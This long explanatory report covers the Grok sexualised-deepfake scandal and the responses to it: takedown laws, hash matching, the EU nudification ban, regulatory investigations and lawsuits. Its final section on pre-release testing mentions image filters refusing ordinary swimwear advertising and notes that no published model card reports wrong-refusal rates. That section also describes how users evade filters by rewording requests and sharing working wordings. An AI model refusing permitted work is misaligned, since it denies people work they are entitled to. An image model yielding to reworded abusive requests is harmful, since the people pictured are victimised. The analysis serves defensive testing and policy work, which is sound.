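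Fontana and colleagues found that 42.2% of their confirmed cases involved removing clothing or increasing nudity. This category includes opening a shirt, so the share that meets the legal definition must be smaller. Changes to a garment's material or transparency occurred in 14.7% of cases, some of which also fell into the first group. Platforms can remove milder pictures under their own rules, but the 2024 audit gives little reason to rely on that. Branum (2025) argues in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* that ambiguities in the Act also leave companies wide latitude in other respects.

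Even a platform that meets the 48-hour deadline could remove a picture after most of its viewers have seen it. Li and colleagues cite research that found attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. At January's estimated rates, Grok would post another 320,000 to 550,000 sexualised pictures in 48 hours.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Its chairman wrote to 15 companies shortly before the deadline, including X, Apple, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet (FTC, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the agency also sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms number each request so that victims can track it. The National Law Review notes that the agency also wants platforms to accept requests from people without accounts.

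A platform that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. A thousand ignored requests could cost it about $53 million if each counted as one violation. But the FTC does not appear to have announced a case against any platform. In September, it was still asking the public for complaints (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Advocates told Axios in May that strong compliance would require taking companies to court (*What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law*, 2026).

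Removal on X still appears to fail even for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the most clearly illegal content. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a September report by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which found CSAM still on the platform and Grok still generating banned content. CSAM has long been illegal, and platforms have had matching tools for it for years, so its continued presence is a bad sign for compliance with newer removal duties.

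### Wrongful removal

Civil-liberties groups opposed the Act's removal rules while Congress was debating them. Their main objection is that a company risks a large penalty for leaving up a picture it should have removed, but little for removing one by mistake. The Act also protects companies that remove lawful material in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic.

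Pfefferkorn worries most about false reports against transgender people, sex workers who post their own pictures, and political speech that the administration dislikes. In a speech to Congress, President Trump said he would use the law for himself too. Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for companies close to the administration, particularly X. If that happened, some platforms could remove too much, while X, which published Grok's pictures, could remove too little.

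The audit of X offers evidence for both supporters and critics of the Act. Supporters can point out that X removed nothing when only its own policy applied, and that victims can't wait for a company to become more conscientious. But X also removed 25 pictures and suspended five accounts because of copyright claims from fictitious women with randomly generated addresses. In an earlier trial, X asked for more information when the researchers sent a very short notice, so it checked that the paperwork was complete, but it evidently didn't establish who was complaining.

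Someone could exploit the same weakness to silence a sex worker. Copyright law gives the person who posted the material a formal way to contest its removal, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not. Adding one to the Act would address part of the objection without lengthening the deadline, because a platform could remove a picture first and restore it if the complaint proved false.

Only the platforms can currently determine how large the problem is. Techdirt (2026) called on them to include requests under the Act in their regular transparency reports. To be useful, those figures would need to show how many requests each platform received, how many it granted and how many removals it later reversed. Li accepts that a law requiring fast removal "risks creating collateral damage", but also points to the burden on victims, who still have to search for the pictures, document them, report them and start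 again when they reappear.

### Britain's rules and the limits of hash matching

Shultz and colleagues, whose audit of the European Parliament covered search results as well as live pictures, report that Britain now has a 48-hour rule too. The European Union has no fixed deadline. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has also investigated X over Grok. In September 2026 it warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026). These include hash matching, which can block a known picture as someone uploads it, so the victim does not have to find and report another copy.

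Platforms already use the technique. StopNCII, a service for adults, lets participating companies recognise pictures that victims have reported. NCMEC's *Take It Down* service, which is separate from the Act of the same name, covers nude, partially nude and sexually explicit pictures taken before the person turned 18.

One simple kind of hash shrinks a picture to a small grey grid and compares the brightness of neighbouring squares. It records a 1 wherever the brightness rises and a 0 wherever it doesn't, which might give a string of 64 digits. To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions at which their strings differ. It declares a match if

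d(a, b) ≤ t

where d is that count and t is a limit the company chooses. Saving a picture at a lower quality might change three or four digits. Cropping or mirroring it can change many more, which is why edited copies often escape. Two unrelated pictures differ at about 32 positions on average, since any one digit agrees by chance about half the time.

A hash records an image's pattern of light and dark, not who it shows or whether that person consented, so it won't match a new fake of the same woman in another pose. Someone with a generator can escape the match without editing the old file, because a new request produces a new picture in seconds.

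Raising the limit t would catch more altered copies but cause more false matches, especially among edits of a single photograph. Two fakes made from the same holiday snapshot may have similar hashes because the beach behind the woman is unchanged, but the original snapshot may have a similar hash too. If the limit is loose enough to catch the second fake, the system could also delete her original photograph. The American duty avoids this problem by covering only known identical copies, and even that may be more than X used to do. In early trials for the audit, X never responded to a copyright complaint about one post by removing the same picture from another, even when both posts were on one account.

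Fontana and colleagues recommend that platforms find ways to identify repeated targeting of the same person. Face recognition could do this, but companies would have to scan and store sensitive data about people's faces. When one group of companies runs both the generator and the network, as with Grok and X, a simpler measure would be to refuse further edits of photographs from a woman's account after she files a removal request. The request is direct evidence, which the generator otherwise lacks, that she objects to such pictures. Someone could still upload her photograph from elsewhere, but she wouldn't have to report each new edit of her own posts.

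### App stores, search engines and payment firms

Some companies can restrict access to a tool or a picture without hosting either. During the Grok scandal, campaigners pressed Apple and Google to remove both Grok and X from their app stores. Removing Grok alone would have left the public @Grok account untouched, since people used it through X. Removing X would have affected far more people who had no part in the abuse. In either case, the websites and the apps already on people's phones would have kept working.

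The app stores did not remove Grok at the height of the scandal, and CBS News could still test the Grok app in late January. Ding and colleagues cite an April 2026 NBC report that Apple had threatened to remove it. Such a threat can work even if the store never acts on it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether this one changed any of Grok's safeguards. The threat suggests that Apple considered removal a realistic option, so its store may be able to apply pressure faster than a regulator.

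Apple was also the only company for which Indicator could not find a dedicated reporting form. Its store let people report an app for "pornography" but had no option for fake intimate images. However, a form for individual pictures would not suit an app store very well, because a victim needs to tell Apple that an app can make such pictures. The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets no deadline for Apple to act on that kind of report.

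Search engines make pictures easier to find, and they can keep linking a victim's name to a picture after it is gone. Google has a removal form for content that falsely shows someone in a sexual act or "an intimate state", wording that seems broader than the American law's definition. But Shultz found 47 records from a deepfake site in Google's results more than a month after the authorities seized the site. In late September, almost four months after the seizure, searches for ten members of the European Parliament still returned results from it.

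These links no longer led to the pictures, so they did much less harm than a live page. But an employer or a voter who saw them could still infer that someone had probably made sexual fakes of a particular woman. A seized site should also be the easiest case for a search engine, because the search engine doesn't have to judge individual pictures or worry much about removing lawful material. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result from a site automatically once authorities seize it. Under European privacy law, victims generally have to request removal one web address at a time.

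Payment firms have a different kind of influence because undressing services need customers' money. Ding and colleagues report that the US National Association of Attorneys General has written to payment companies and search engines about their part in the trade.

Card networks can't keep up by cutting off only the sites named in a letter, because some undressing sites already route card payments through cryptocurrency companies. Shultz and colleagues propose legally requiring app stores, payment providers and web hosts to check whom they serve, and holding them liable if they fail to prevent abuse. This would affect even undressing sites that ignore every removal request, as long as those sites still depended on companies subject to the law. It would do less about open-weight models that people run at home.

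## Laws and enforcement against the makers of the tools

A law can target the user who makes an image, the platform that spreads it, or the company that built the tool. A takedown request affects neither the user nor the toolmaker. When the Grok scandal broke, the clearest rules applied to users and platforms. Regulators and plaintiffs have since tried to apply older privacy and consumer laws to xAI as a toolmaker, and the European Union has written a new ban for toolmakers in general.

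### Users, platforms and toolmakers

Many laws punish users for sharing an image, and some also punish them for making one. But when a chatbot produces the image, it is unclear who made it, and several of the 63 American state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed don't settle this. The maker could be the user who typed the request, the company whose model generated the picture or, with a downloaded model, the hobbyist who trained it to depict a particular woman. Prosecutors would have the easiest case against the user, because he knew what he wanted. Criminal laws generally require knowledge or intent, and the company usually didn't know about the picture until its computers had produced it.

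British law avoids part of this problem. It already prohibited sharing, or threatening to share, an intimate image without consent, including an AI-generated one. Since February 6, 2026, about a month after the peak on X, it has also prohibited creating such an image or requesting its creation (Ofcom, 2026). The law therefore covers a user who asks @Grok for such an image, whether a court regards him or xAI as the creator.

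Prosecutors can't keep up with a tool like Grok by pursuing one user at a time. If, for example, British users had requested 1% of the 1.8 million pictures in the lower January estimate, the police would have had 18,000 pictures to investigate from nine days. The threat of prosecution may still deter casual users who make their requests in public. But a law that applies only to users suits the companies, which argue that whoever typed the request is responsible.

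| Law | User | Platform | Toolmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK creation offence | Yes, for creating or requesting an image | Not its target | Not its target |
| UK Online Safety Act | No | Yes | Only if the tool searches the web, lets users share with one another or makes pornography |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes, for publishing | Yes, for failing to remove | Only if it also runs a forum for users' content |
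| EU Digital Services Act | No | Yes | Only where the tool is part of a platform |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Only professional users | Not as a platform | Yes |
| Canada's privacy law for businesses | Not for personal purposes | Yes | Yes |

### What the European Union banned

The European ban took effect on December 2, 2026, as an addition to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's original proposal to amend the Act did not include the ban. National governments and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Lawmakers had been pushing for it since the Grok scandal, and Parliament refused to accept a deal without it, The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports. The other amendments mostly loosened the Act.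 They delayed the obligations on many high-risk systems until December 2027, according to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a European digital-rights group.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The consent must be for that particular picture, so a woman who agrees to one has not agreed to the next. A separate clause prohibits systems that make CSAM. A company breaks these rules by offering a system in either of two situations:

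- The company intends the system to make such material, as the operator of an undressing app does.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains that the rule on foreseeable outcomes extends the ban to general-purpose generators and chatbots. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini remain legal only if their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web had described the political deal as a ban on tools whose "primary purpose" is to undress people or show them in sexual scenes, which would not have covered any of the three.

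Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, so a company can't excuse a failure just by showing that users reworded their requests, the explanation xAI and Musk gave in January. The company must also correct misuse that it notices or that others report.

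The regulation sets no maximum miss rate, though. The two checks in OpenAI's April 2026 test together missed 4% of forbidden pictures, and the regulation leaves unclear whether that is adequate. The requirement to demonstrate results may matter more than any specific limit, because a company that hasn't measured its safeguards will struggle to defend them.

The ban leaves out much of what people made with Grok. Its list of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks, which the American definition omits, but the ban expressly excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. It therefore doesn't prohibit an edit that puts a stranger in an ordinary bikini or removes a woman's hijab. A company could comply by using a filter that detects only nudity, but that filter would have let through most of the bikini pictures on X.

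The ban also excludes pictures of invented people, cartoons and physically impossible bodies. It does not cover apps for trying on clothes if they expose no intimate parts. It allows edits to an existing intimate picture, such as a changed background, as long as they expose nothing more and don't alter the sexual activity shown. A realistic body is covered even in an unrealistic setting, so a nude picture of a celebrity in a giant's hand would fall under the ban, but some of the partly clothed versions that WIRED found on Grok's website probably would not.

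Companies may still sell a tool intended for intimate pictures if it can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The undressing sites that Gibson and colleagues studied would have to change completely to meet this condition. Makers of general-purpose generators can more simply block all intimate pictures of real people.

Most individual users fall outside the ban because it applies to "deployers", a term that under the AI Act excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Cases such as someone undressing a classmate's photograph at home are therefore left to criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making such a picture and then publishing it, where this is likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't require them to criminalise making a picture that is kept private.

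Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Köver reports that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the modified version as if it were a new system. This addresses a concern raised by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that making the original developers liable for every misuse would stifle open research and leave the market to a few large companies. But the original developer falls outside the rule on foreseeable outcomes only if a user needs a "significant technical modification" to get a forbidden image. It is unclear whether that includes a small add-on that a hobbyist can train in 15 minutes or anyone can download ready-made.

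### Who enforces the ban

Köver's description of enforcement as mainly a national task, with the Commission's AI Office coordinating, is right for most undressing sites, which typically build on someone else's model. But the regulation gives the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems embedded in very large platforms and, with a few exceptions, for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Grok meets both descriptions, so the Commission would normally handle a case against it.

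National enforcement has started unevenly. Germany's regulator has more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. The operators had known the deadline since July, and evidently most did not withdraw voluntarily, though one day is too short to judge a law.

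The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. The lower limit is sensible for a start-up with an imperfect filter, but it also protects businesses whose only product is abuse. An undressing site with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000. Even if one small company earned in a single year the whole $36 million that Indicator estimated for 85 sites, its maximum fine would be about $2.5 million. Authorities would do more damage to such a business by shutting it out of the market, provided they could find its operators.

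On the day the ban began, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, which lead users to nudification apps, how they were preventing the apps' spread, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The Commission's guidelines on applying the ban are still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027, so companies don't yet know exactly how it will interpret terms such as "adequate".

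### Why Canada held the companies responsible

In a finding on the same conduct, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada applied a general privacy law and rejected the companies' argument that responsibility lay with users.

An invented picture of a real woman is still her personal information because it appears to be about her. Canadian guidance generally requires express consent when information is sensitive, when the person wouldn't expect its use, or when that use risks significant harm. Sexualised deepfakes meet all three conditions. Someone who posts a holiday photograph doesn't expect a stranger to make a sexual version with an AI tool and publish it.

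The Commissioner found that xAI and X Corp. had their own duty to ensure valid consent and had breached it. The law covers organisations that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of commercial activity. According to the companies' privacy policies, xAI collects users' prompts, uploaded pictures and Grok's output, and X Corp. collects posts and interactions. The companies also built the tool, hosted it and offered it to users as part of their business. Their purpose is therefore commercial, even if a user's is personal or artistic.

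The law requires both consent and a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Commissioner accepted that both companies had a genuine business interest in an image editor, but not in one that allowed nonconsensual sexualised deepfakes. They could probably have offered a safer editor at a comparable cost, and the harm to the people pictured far outweighed the benefit to the companies. According to the report, checking consent on a public chatbot may be impractical, but a company can't use this difficulty as an excuse when its own design choices created it, and must prevent sexualised deepfakes if it can't verify consent.

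The Commissioner confined the case to sexualised deepfakes, which are sensitive enough to require express consent. The reasoning therefore doesn't extend to every group photograph that someone edits online, though these also contain other people's personal information. It also relies on the companies hosting the tool, and would be much harder to apply to the developer of an open-weight model that people run at home, because the developer never receives the photograph. The report describes sexualised deepfakes as showing people in "sexually explicit situations", so it doesn't settle how the law treats an ordinary bikini edit.

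The Commissioner made five recommendations in June 2026:

- suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies could show that their safeguards were sufficient
- introduce a formal process within six months for anticipating privacy problems with new products
- provide an annual independent audit of the safeguards, with statistics
- show within six months that they were regularly looking for sexualised deepfakes instead of waiting for a scandal
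- report within three months on better warnings to users and better assessments before release.

The companies accepted everything except the suspension, which they said was unwarranted because of the safeguards they had recently added. The Commissioner wanted the tool switched off until the companies had shown that it was safe, but they wanted to keep it running while they improved it. They promised only that the new measures would "improve" their ability to prevent misuse.

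Under Canada's privacy law for businesses, the Commissioner can investigate and make recommendations but must go to the Federal Court for a binding order. The companies could therefore reject the one recommendation that would have stopped the pictures immediately. The six-month deadlines for the other recommendations expire around December 11, 2026.

### The investigations still open

Ofcom can impose penalties, but it had not reached even a provisional finding on X by mid-October. It contacted X on January 5, opened an investigation on January 12 and sent legally binding demands for information the following week. Ofcom's public case record, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), shows that the regulator narrowed the investigation in October to X's duties on illegal content.

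Ofcom set aside the part of its case about children's access to pornography on X. It had found that some accounts could see age-restricted material without proving their age, and X fixed the fault. It was not directly related to the reports about Grok, so the narrower case still covers intimate image abuse and CSAM. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It must first issue a provisional notice and give X a chance to respond. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

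Ofcom can't investigate illegal images that people make with standalone Grok. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users encounter one another's content, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot used privately may be none of these. If the chatbot makes pornography, its provider has to keep children from seeing it, but this rule doesn't protect the woman in the picture. In February, Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks. The same sexual edit could fall under the Act when @Grok posts it on X but mostly outside it when someone makes it in the app.

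Privacy law covers that gap better because it applies to any way a company uses someone's data. On February 3, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office began investigating whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully in developing and deploying Grok, and whether they had appropriate safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for much of the EU, opened an inquiry later that month. Neither appears to have published a decision. Both regulators could reach the same conclusion as Canada's, and both can enforce their decisions.

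The European Commission opened a case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will cover whether X identified and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, including gender-based violence, before adding them. X should also have sent the Commission a special report on Grok before launch if the functions had a critical impact on the platform's risks. The case was still undecided on December 3, when Vergnolle called it a test of whether the law can work at all.

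Much of that case depends on whether Grok is part of X. X's annual risk reports do not mention Grok, an omission that might be defensible if Grok were an unrelated product. Vergnolle, who studied how the companies are legally and technically connected, concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that X had to assess. Vergnolle therefore doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced its existing rules. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen argues that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

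Both have a point. The Commission could already act over @Grok under the older law, and the lack of a ban did not cause the Commission's slowness. But the older law is about platforms and does little about undressing websites or private apps, which the new ban covers. The new ban can't be used to punish what happened in January, because it did not yet exist.

Paris prosecutors are conducting a criminal investigation and searched X's French offices in February. In March they suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report cited by Vergnolle. This is so far only a suspicion, but if proved, it would make the case about deliberate encouragement rather than a failed filter. California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14 and soon afterwards ordered xAI to stop making and distributing such images. Oregon and Virginia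 went further in November by suing.

### Lawsuits and the companies' defences

Private plaintiffs can sue without waiting for a regulator, but they need a law that covers their claim. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January, and xAI responded by suing her in Texas, where its terms of service require users to bring disputes. Three teenagers from Tennessee brought a proposed class action over sexual images of them as minors. Baltimore's city government sued under its consumer-protection law. This lets the city argue that the companies misled residents about a product, and it doesn't have to prove an injury to each woman pictured. Vergnolle notes that complaints against xAI go beyond its filters. One alleges that it trained its model on CSAM and another that it lacked "industry-standard guardrails", but both allegations are unproven.

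The British MP Jess Asato is asking for a more specific remedy. She filed a High Court claim in June, alleging misuse of private information and breaches of data-protection law, and in July asked the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against sexualised images of her, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. News reports give different dates for the case because some use the first filing and others the second. The images appeared after she had criticised Musk and Grok in public, and include a video that she says showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault.

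Asato's lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. If the court agrees, other victims could use the same reasoning. The order itself might help only her, because xAI could comply by blocking her name and face. A private woman would then need her own lawsuit to get the same protection. Blocking a face requires the company to recognise it, so each such order would add another person's biometric data to a list.

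In the United States, a central issue is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects X from most claims over a fake that a user made elsewhere and posted. It is much less likely to protect xAI when Grok makes the fake, because the protection doesn't extend to content that a company helped to create or develop. Grok generates the picture, including the invented body, in response to a few words from the user.

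xAI can reply that the user determines the content and Grok only carries out the instruction, much as a word processor does. It made almost the same argument in Canada. The comparison is weak for nudification, since the user couldn't draw the picture and doesn't decide most of what is in it.

X Corp. has a better argument because xAI operates the @Grok account. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that in many ways the account "is like any other user account on X". If a court accepted that description, X Corp. could argue that it only hosted another company's posts, but xAI would look even more like their author. A plaintiff would answer that X Corp. isn't a neutral host, because it built the chatbot into its own network and earned subscription money from people who used it.

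Free speech is the other main defence. State supreme courts in Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures without consent, largely because those laws protect privacy. A fake discloses no private fact about the woman's body, so a defendant can argue that those rulings don't apply. The counterargument is that Citron's broader idea of sexual privacy covers fakes too, but it is unclear whether American courts would accept that as a reason to restrict speech. They would probably uphold a narrow law about realistic sexual pictures of identifiable people more readily than one covering anything demeaning.

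European lawmakers made a similar calculation. The European Union justifies the ban's interference with free expression partly on the grounds that it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people, and only changes that increase nudity or explicitness. These limits make the ban easier to defend against charges of censorship, but they also exclude most of the bikini edits.

### The countries that blocked Grok

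Three Asian governments acted before any of these cases had progressed far. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines followed within about a week. All three had restored access by early February, after the companies promised further safeguards. The Canadian investigation took almost five months to produce a report, and Ofcom's has lasted almost eleven months without a published finding.

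A block works quickly because the company loses its users and income until it satisfies the government. It keeps both during an investigation, so it loses nothing by arguing about every step. SpaceX later warned investors about losing access to markets, which suggests that it saw the blocks as a business risk.

The blocks' effect on the product is harder to establish. X introduced its paywall on January 8, before the first block. It announced the limit on revealing clothing on January 14, after Indonesia and Malaysia had acted, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, and amid worldwide criticism. Any of these could have prompted the announcement. Reuters and CBS News were still obtaining sexualised edits in late January, as governments were accepting the companies' promises. X's broader restrictions depended on local law, and those tests took place mainly in Britain and the United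 States, so they don't rule out better results in Indonesia.

The governments also gave up their leverage when they restored access. Companies can easily promise safeguards that a ministry would struggle to check, particularly in private chats. The governments could have kept more control by restoring access in stages, with each stage conditional on an independent test. Canada's proposed suspension would have worked similarly if the Commissioner had been able to order it.

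Blocking a chatbot restricts free expression because it cuts off everyone who uses it for lawful purposes. A government that can block a service over sexual deepfakes can use the same powers against political criticism. People can often get around a block with software that disguises their location, so the most determined abusers may be among the least affected. Ofcom says that British law sets a high bar for blocking a site and that it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely, partly for this reason.

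The censorship objection is weaker against an order limited to one function. Switching off edits of real people's photographs for a few weeks would inconvenience shops and families, but it would not affect Grok's text, X's posts or pictures of imaginary people. According to Vergnolle, European regulators also face intense pressure from the US administration to enforce their platform rules less strictly. This pressure gives them a practical reason to choose narrow measures and to start with CSAM, which almost everyone agrees is illegal.

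## What testing before release could have caught

Most of these legal cases concern pictures that already exist, but a developer can look for the same failures before launch by sending the tool forbidden requests and counting the pictures it produces. xAI and X Corp. assessed some of Grok's risks in advance but left out the features that later caused most of the harm.

### What xAI and X Corp. assessed

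Each company had written a privacy impact assessment, an analysis of how a product could harm people's privacy and how the company will limit that harm. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X Corp.'s assessment covered only the older Aurora model. xAI switched to Grok Imagine in July 2025, but X Corp. didn't add the new model to its assessment until March 2026, two months after the scandal.

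xAI's own assessment covered Grok in general but left out the public @Grok account. The Commissioner agreed that the account involved no new processing of data, but thought that its public replies called for a separate assessment. An assessment that asks only what data a system handles can easily miss the effect of publishing the result.

xAI did foresee the misuse in general terms. Its assessment mentioned that people could use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, given the existing safeguards. One of these was a cap on how many requests people could send without logging in. xAI expected the cap to push abusers into using accounts that it could identify and ban.

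That plan assumes an abuser who is afraid of being identified, but the people who tagged @Grok in January made their requests publicly from their own X accounts. According to the Commissioner, xAI had not considered that many users might make such pictures if its safeguards were too weak. A company can plan to find an occasional blackmailer and close his account, but it can't investigate a crowd quickly enough, so it has to rely on the filters.

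These assessments were written analyses, not trials of the product. X Corp. said it had also carried out a security assessment when it built Grok into X. The Commissioner's report describes no test in which either company sent the image editor forbidden requests and counted how many it failed to block, though the companies may have run such tests without mentioning them.

### What other developers publish

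OpenAI and Google publish a card with each major model. The table compares what four of their cards from 2026 report about safety.

| Card | Hostile prompts that produced an unsafe picture | Separate score for edits of real people | Rate of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Images 2.0 | 0.9% (0.8% in thinking mode) | No | No |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5 | 1.1% and 1.4% for its two versions | No | No |
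| Google, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Not given | No | No |
| Google, Gemini Omni Flash (video) | Not given | No | No |

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden pictures of many kinds, including violence. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. The model made 685 forbidden pictures, and the filters missed 27 of them. That is 3.9% of the forbidden pictures but 0.9% of the prompts, because most prompts produced something acceptable.

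The difference between these two rates is larger in thinking mode, where the filters missed 12.5% of the forbidden pictures. The overall result was still slightly better because the model made far fewer such pictures. The overall rate affects users, but the filters' own miss rate shows how much protection would remain if people found a way to make the model more compliant.

The card for Images 2.5 is more useful because it reports results by subject. OpenAI says the main new version produced unsafe pictures for 0.52% of sexual prompts, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. The smallest test that fits all the published percentages would have had 193 sexual prompts, with one failure for the new version and four for Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures was statistically significant. One failure in 193 prompts is also compatible with a true failure rate as high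 as 2.4%.

OpenAI puts compromising pictures of real people under "Other" rather than in the sexual category, together with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards and "image-based requests". The main version produced unsafe pictures from 1.64% of prompts in the "Other" category, three times its rate for sexual ones, but readers can't tell how many of these prompts involved an uploaded photograph of a woman. The cards therefore give no score for making compromising pictures from such photographs, the task behind the abuse on X.

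Results from different system cards are also hard to compare. Images 2.0 produced unsafe pictures from 0.9% of prompts in its own card, but from 1.64% when OpenAI used it as the baseline for its successor. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grading or the safeguards.

Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gives scores for how well the model edits characters, with margins of error and a comparison with Grok Imagine, but no safety scores. It lists the kinds of safety testing Google carried out, including checks by people outside the development team and attempts by specialist teams to make the model break its rules. It names policies on CSAM, sexually explicit content and harassment, but does not list NCII separately.

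Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) divides the safety problem for its video editor into "intentional adversarial misuse" and failures during "benign use". Many of the requests on X fit neither description. A man who openly asked for an image of a stranger in a bikini was not trying to trick the filter, but his purpose was not benign either. A team that tests only clever attacks and innocent requests could miss openly abusive ones.

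None of the four cards reports how often the safeguards refuse permissible requests, although OpenAI (2025) reported this rate for the image generator it launched in March 2025. Without that rate, a tool that refused everything would appear perfect. In a Google developer forum thread about *Nano Banana Pro*, users complain that the filters block ordinary swimwear advertising. Such complaints can't show how often this happens, so developers should publish the rate.

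### How large a test has to be

Suppose a developer sends n forbidden requests and the safeguards stop every one. If the true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, the probability of this clean result is (1 − m)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

If a safeguard blocks all n prompts in a random sample of abusive requests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate for such requests is no higher than about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

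| Clean tests in a row | Highest plausible miss rate | Forbidden images per million forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true numbers may be much lower. But a developer that stops after 3,000 clean tests can't rule out 1,000 abusive pictures for every million attempts. If OpenAI's 193 sexual prompts had produced no failures, the limit would still have been about 1.6%, or 16,000 per million.

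Showing that a safeguard often fails takes far fewer tests than confirming that it rarely does. If a tool grants half of all abusive requests, ten tests will reveal at least one failure about 999 times out of 1,000. Grok granted 82% of Reuters' requests in January 2026, and a former worker estimated that it had granted about 90% of undressing requests the previous spring. One tester could probably have found the problem in an afternoon, if xAI counted a bikini picture as a failure.

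The 3/n rule is valid only if real requests resemble the tests and each test is independent, and neither is likely. A set of 3,000 prompts might consist of 100 ideas with 30 small variations each. If the filter treats all variations of an idea alike, the developer has in effect run 100 tests, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 3%.

Users also learn from one another. If a filter stops 999 of 1,000 possible wordings and people choose a wording at random, the miss rate is 0.1%, and a million requests produce 1,000 pictures. Once someone publicly shows which wording works and one user in ten copies it, a million requests to the same filter produce about 100,000 pictures. On X, other people could learn a working wording from every successful request.

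OpenAI cautions that its results apply to a fixed set of hostile prompts. If a developer repeatedly adjusts its filters to improve the score on such a set, the score will improve more than the protection does. A fixed set can also make a tool look less safe than it is in ordinary use, because the prompts are unusually difficult. Such a set is most useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old failure.

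To learn what persistent users can do, a developer also needs testers who can change their wording after each refusal and keep trying over a long conversation. The developer should then report how many testers got a forbidden picture within, say, 20 attempts or an hour. This figure is a better measure of the risk a woman faces from someone determined to make a picture of her than the failure rate for single prompts.

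### What to count as a failure

A grader that applies the developer's policy will pass anything the policy allows. If the policy bans only nudity, a tool that edits photos of strangers to show them in bikinis can get a perfect score. Testers therefore need to define failure by the harm to the person pictured, and to give the grader the original photograph as well as the result so that it can check whether the edit exposed more of her body, put her in a sexual pose or degraded her in some other way.

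Such a test should draw on the public record from Grok. Few of the abusive requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed were for swimwear, so a test of only bikini requests would have missed most of them. The test should also include more revealing versions of ordinary clothes, changes of pose, transparent clothing, removal of a hijab, and scenes of captivity or injury that show little skin. Testers should try each kind of edit on images of men as well as women, because one reporter found that Grok would still undress him after the January fixes.

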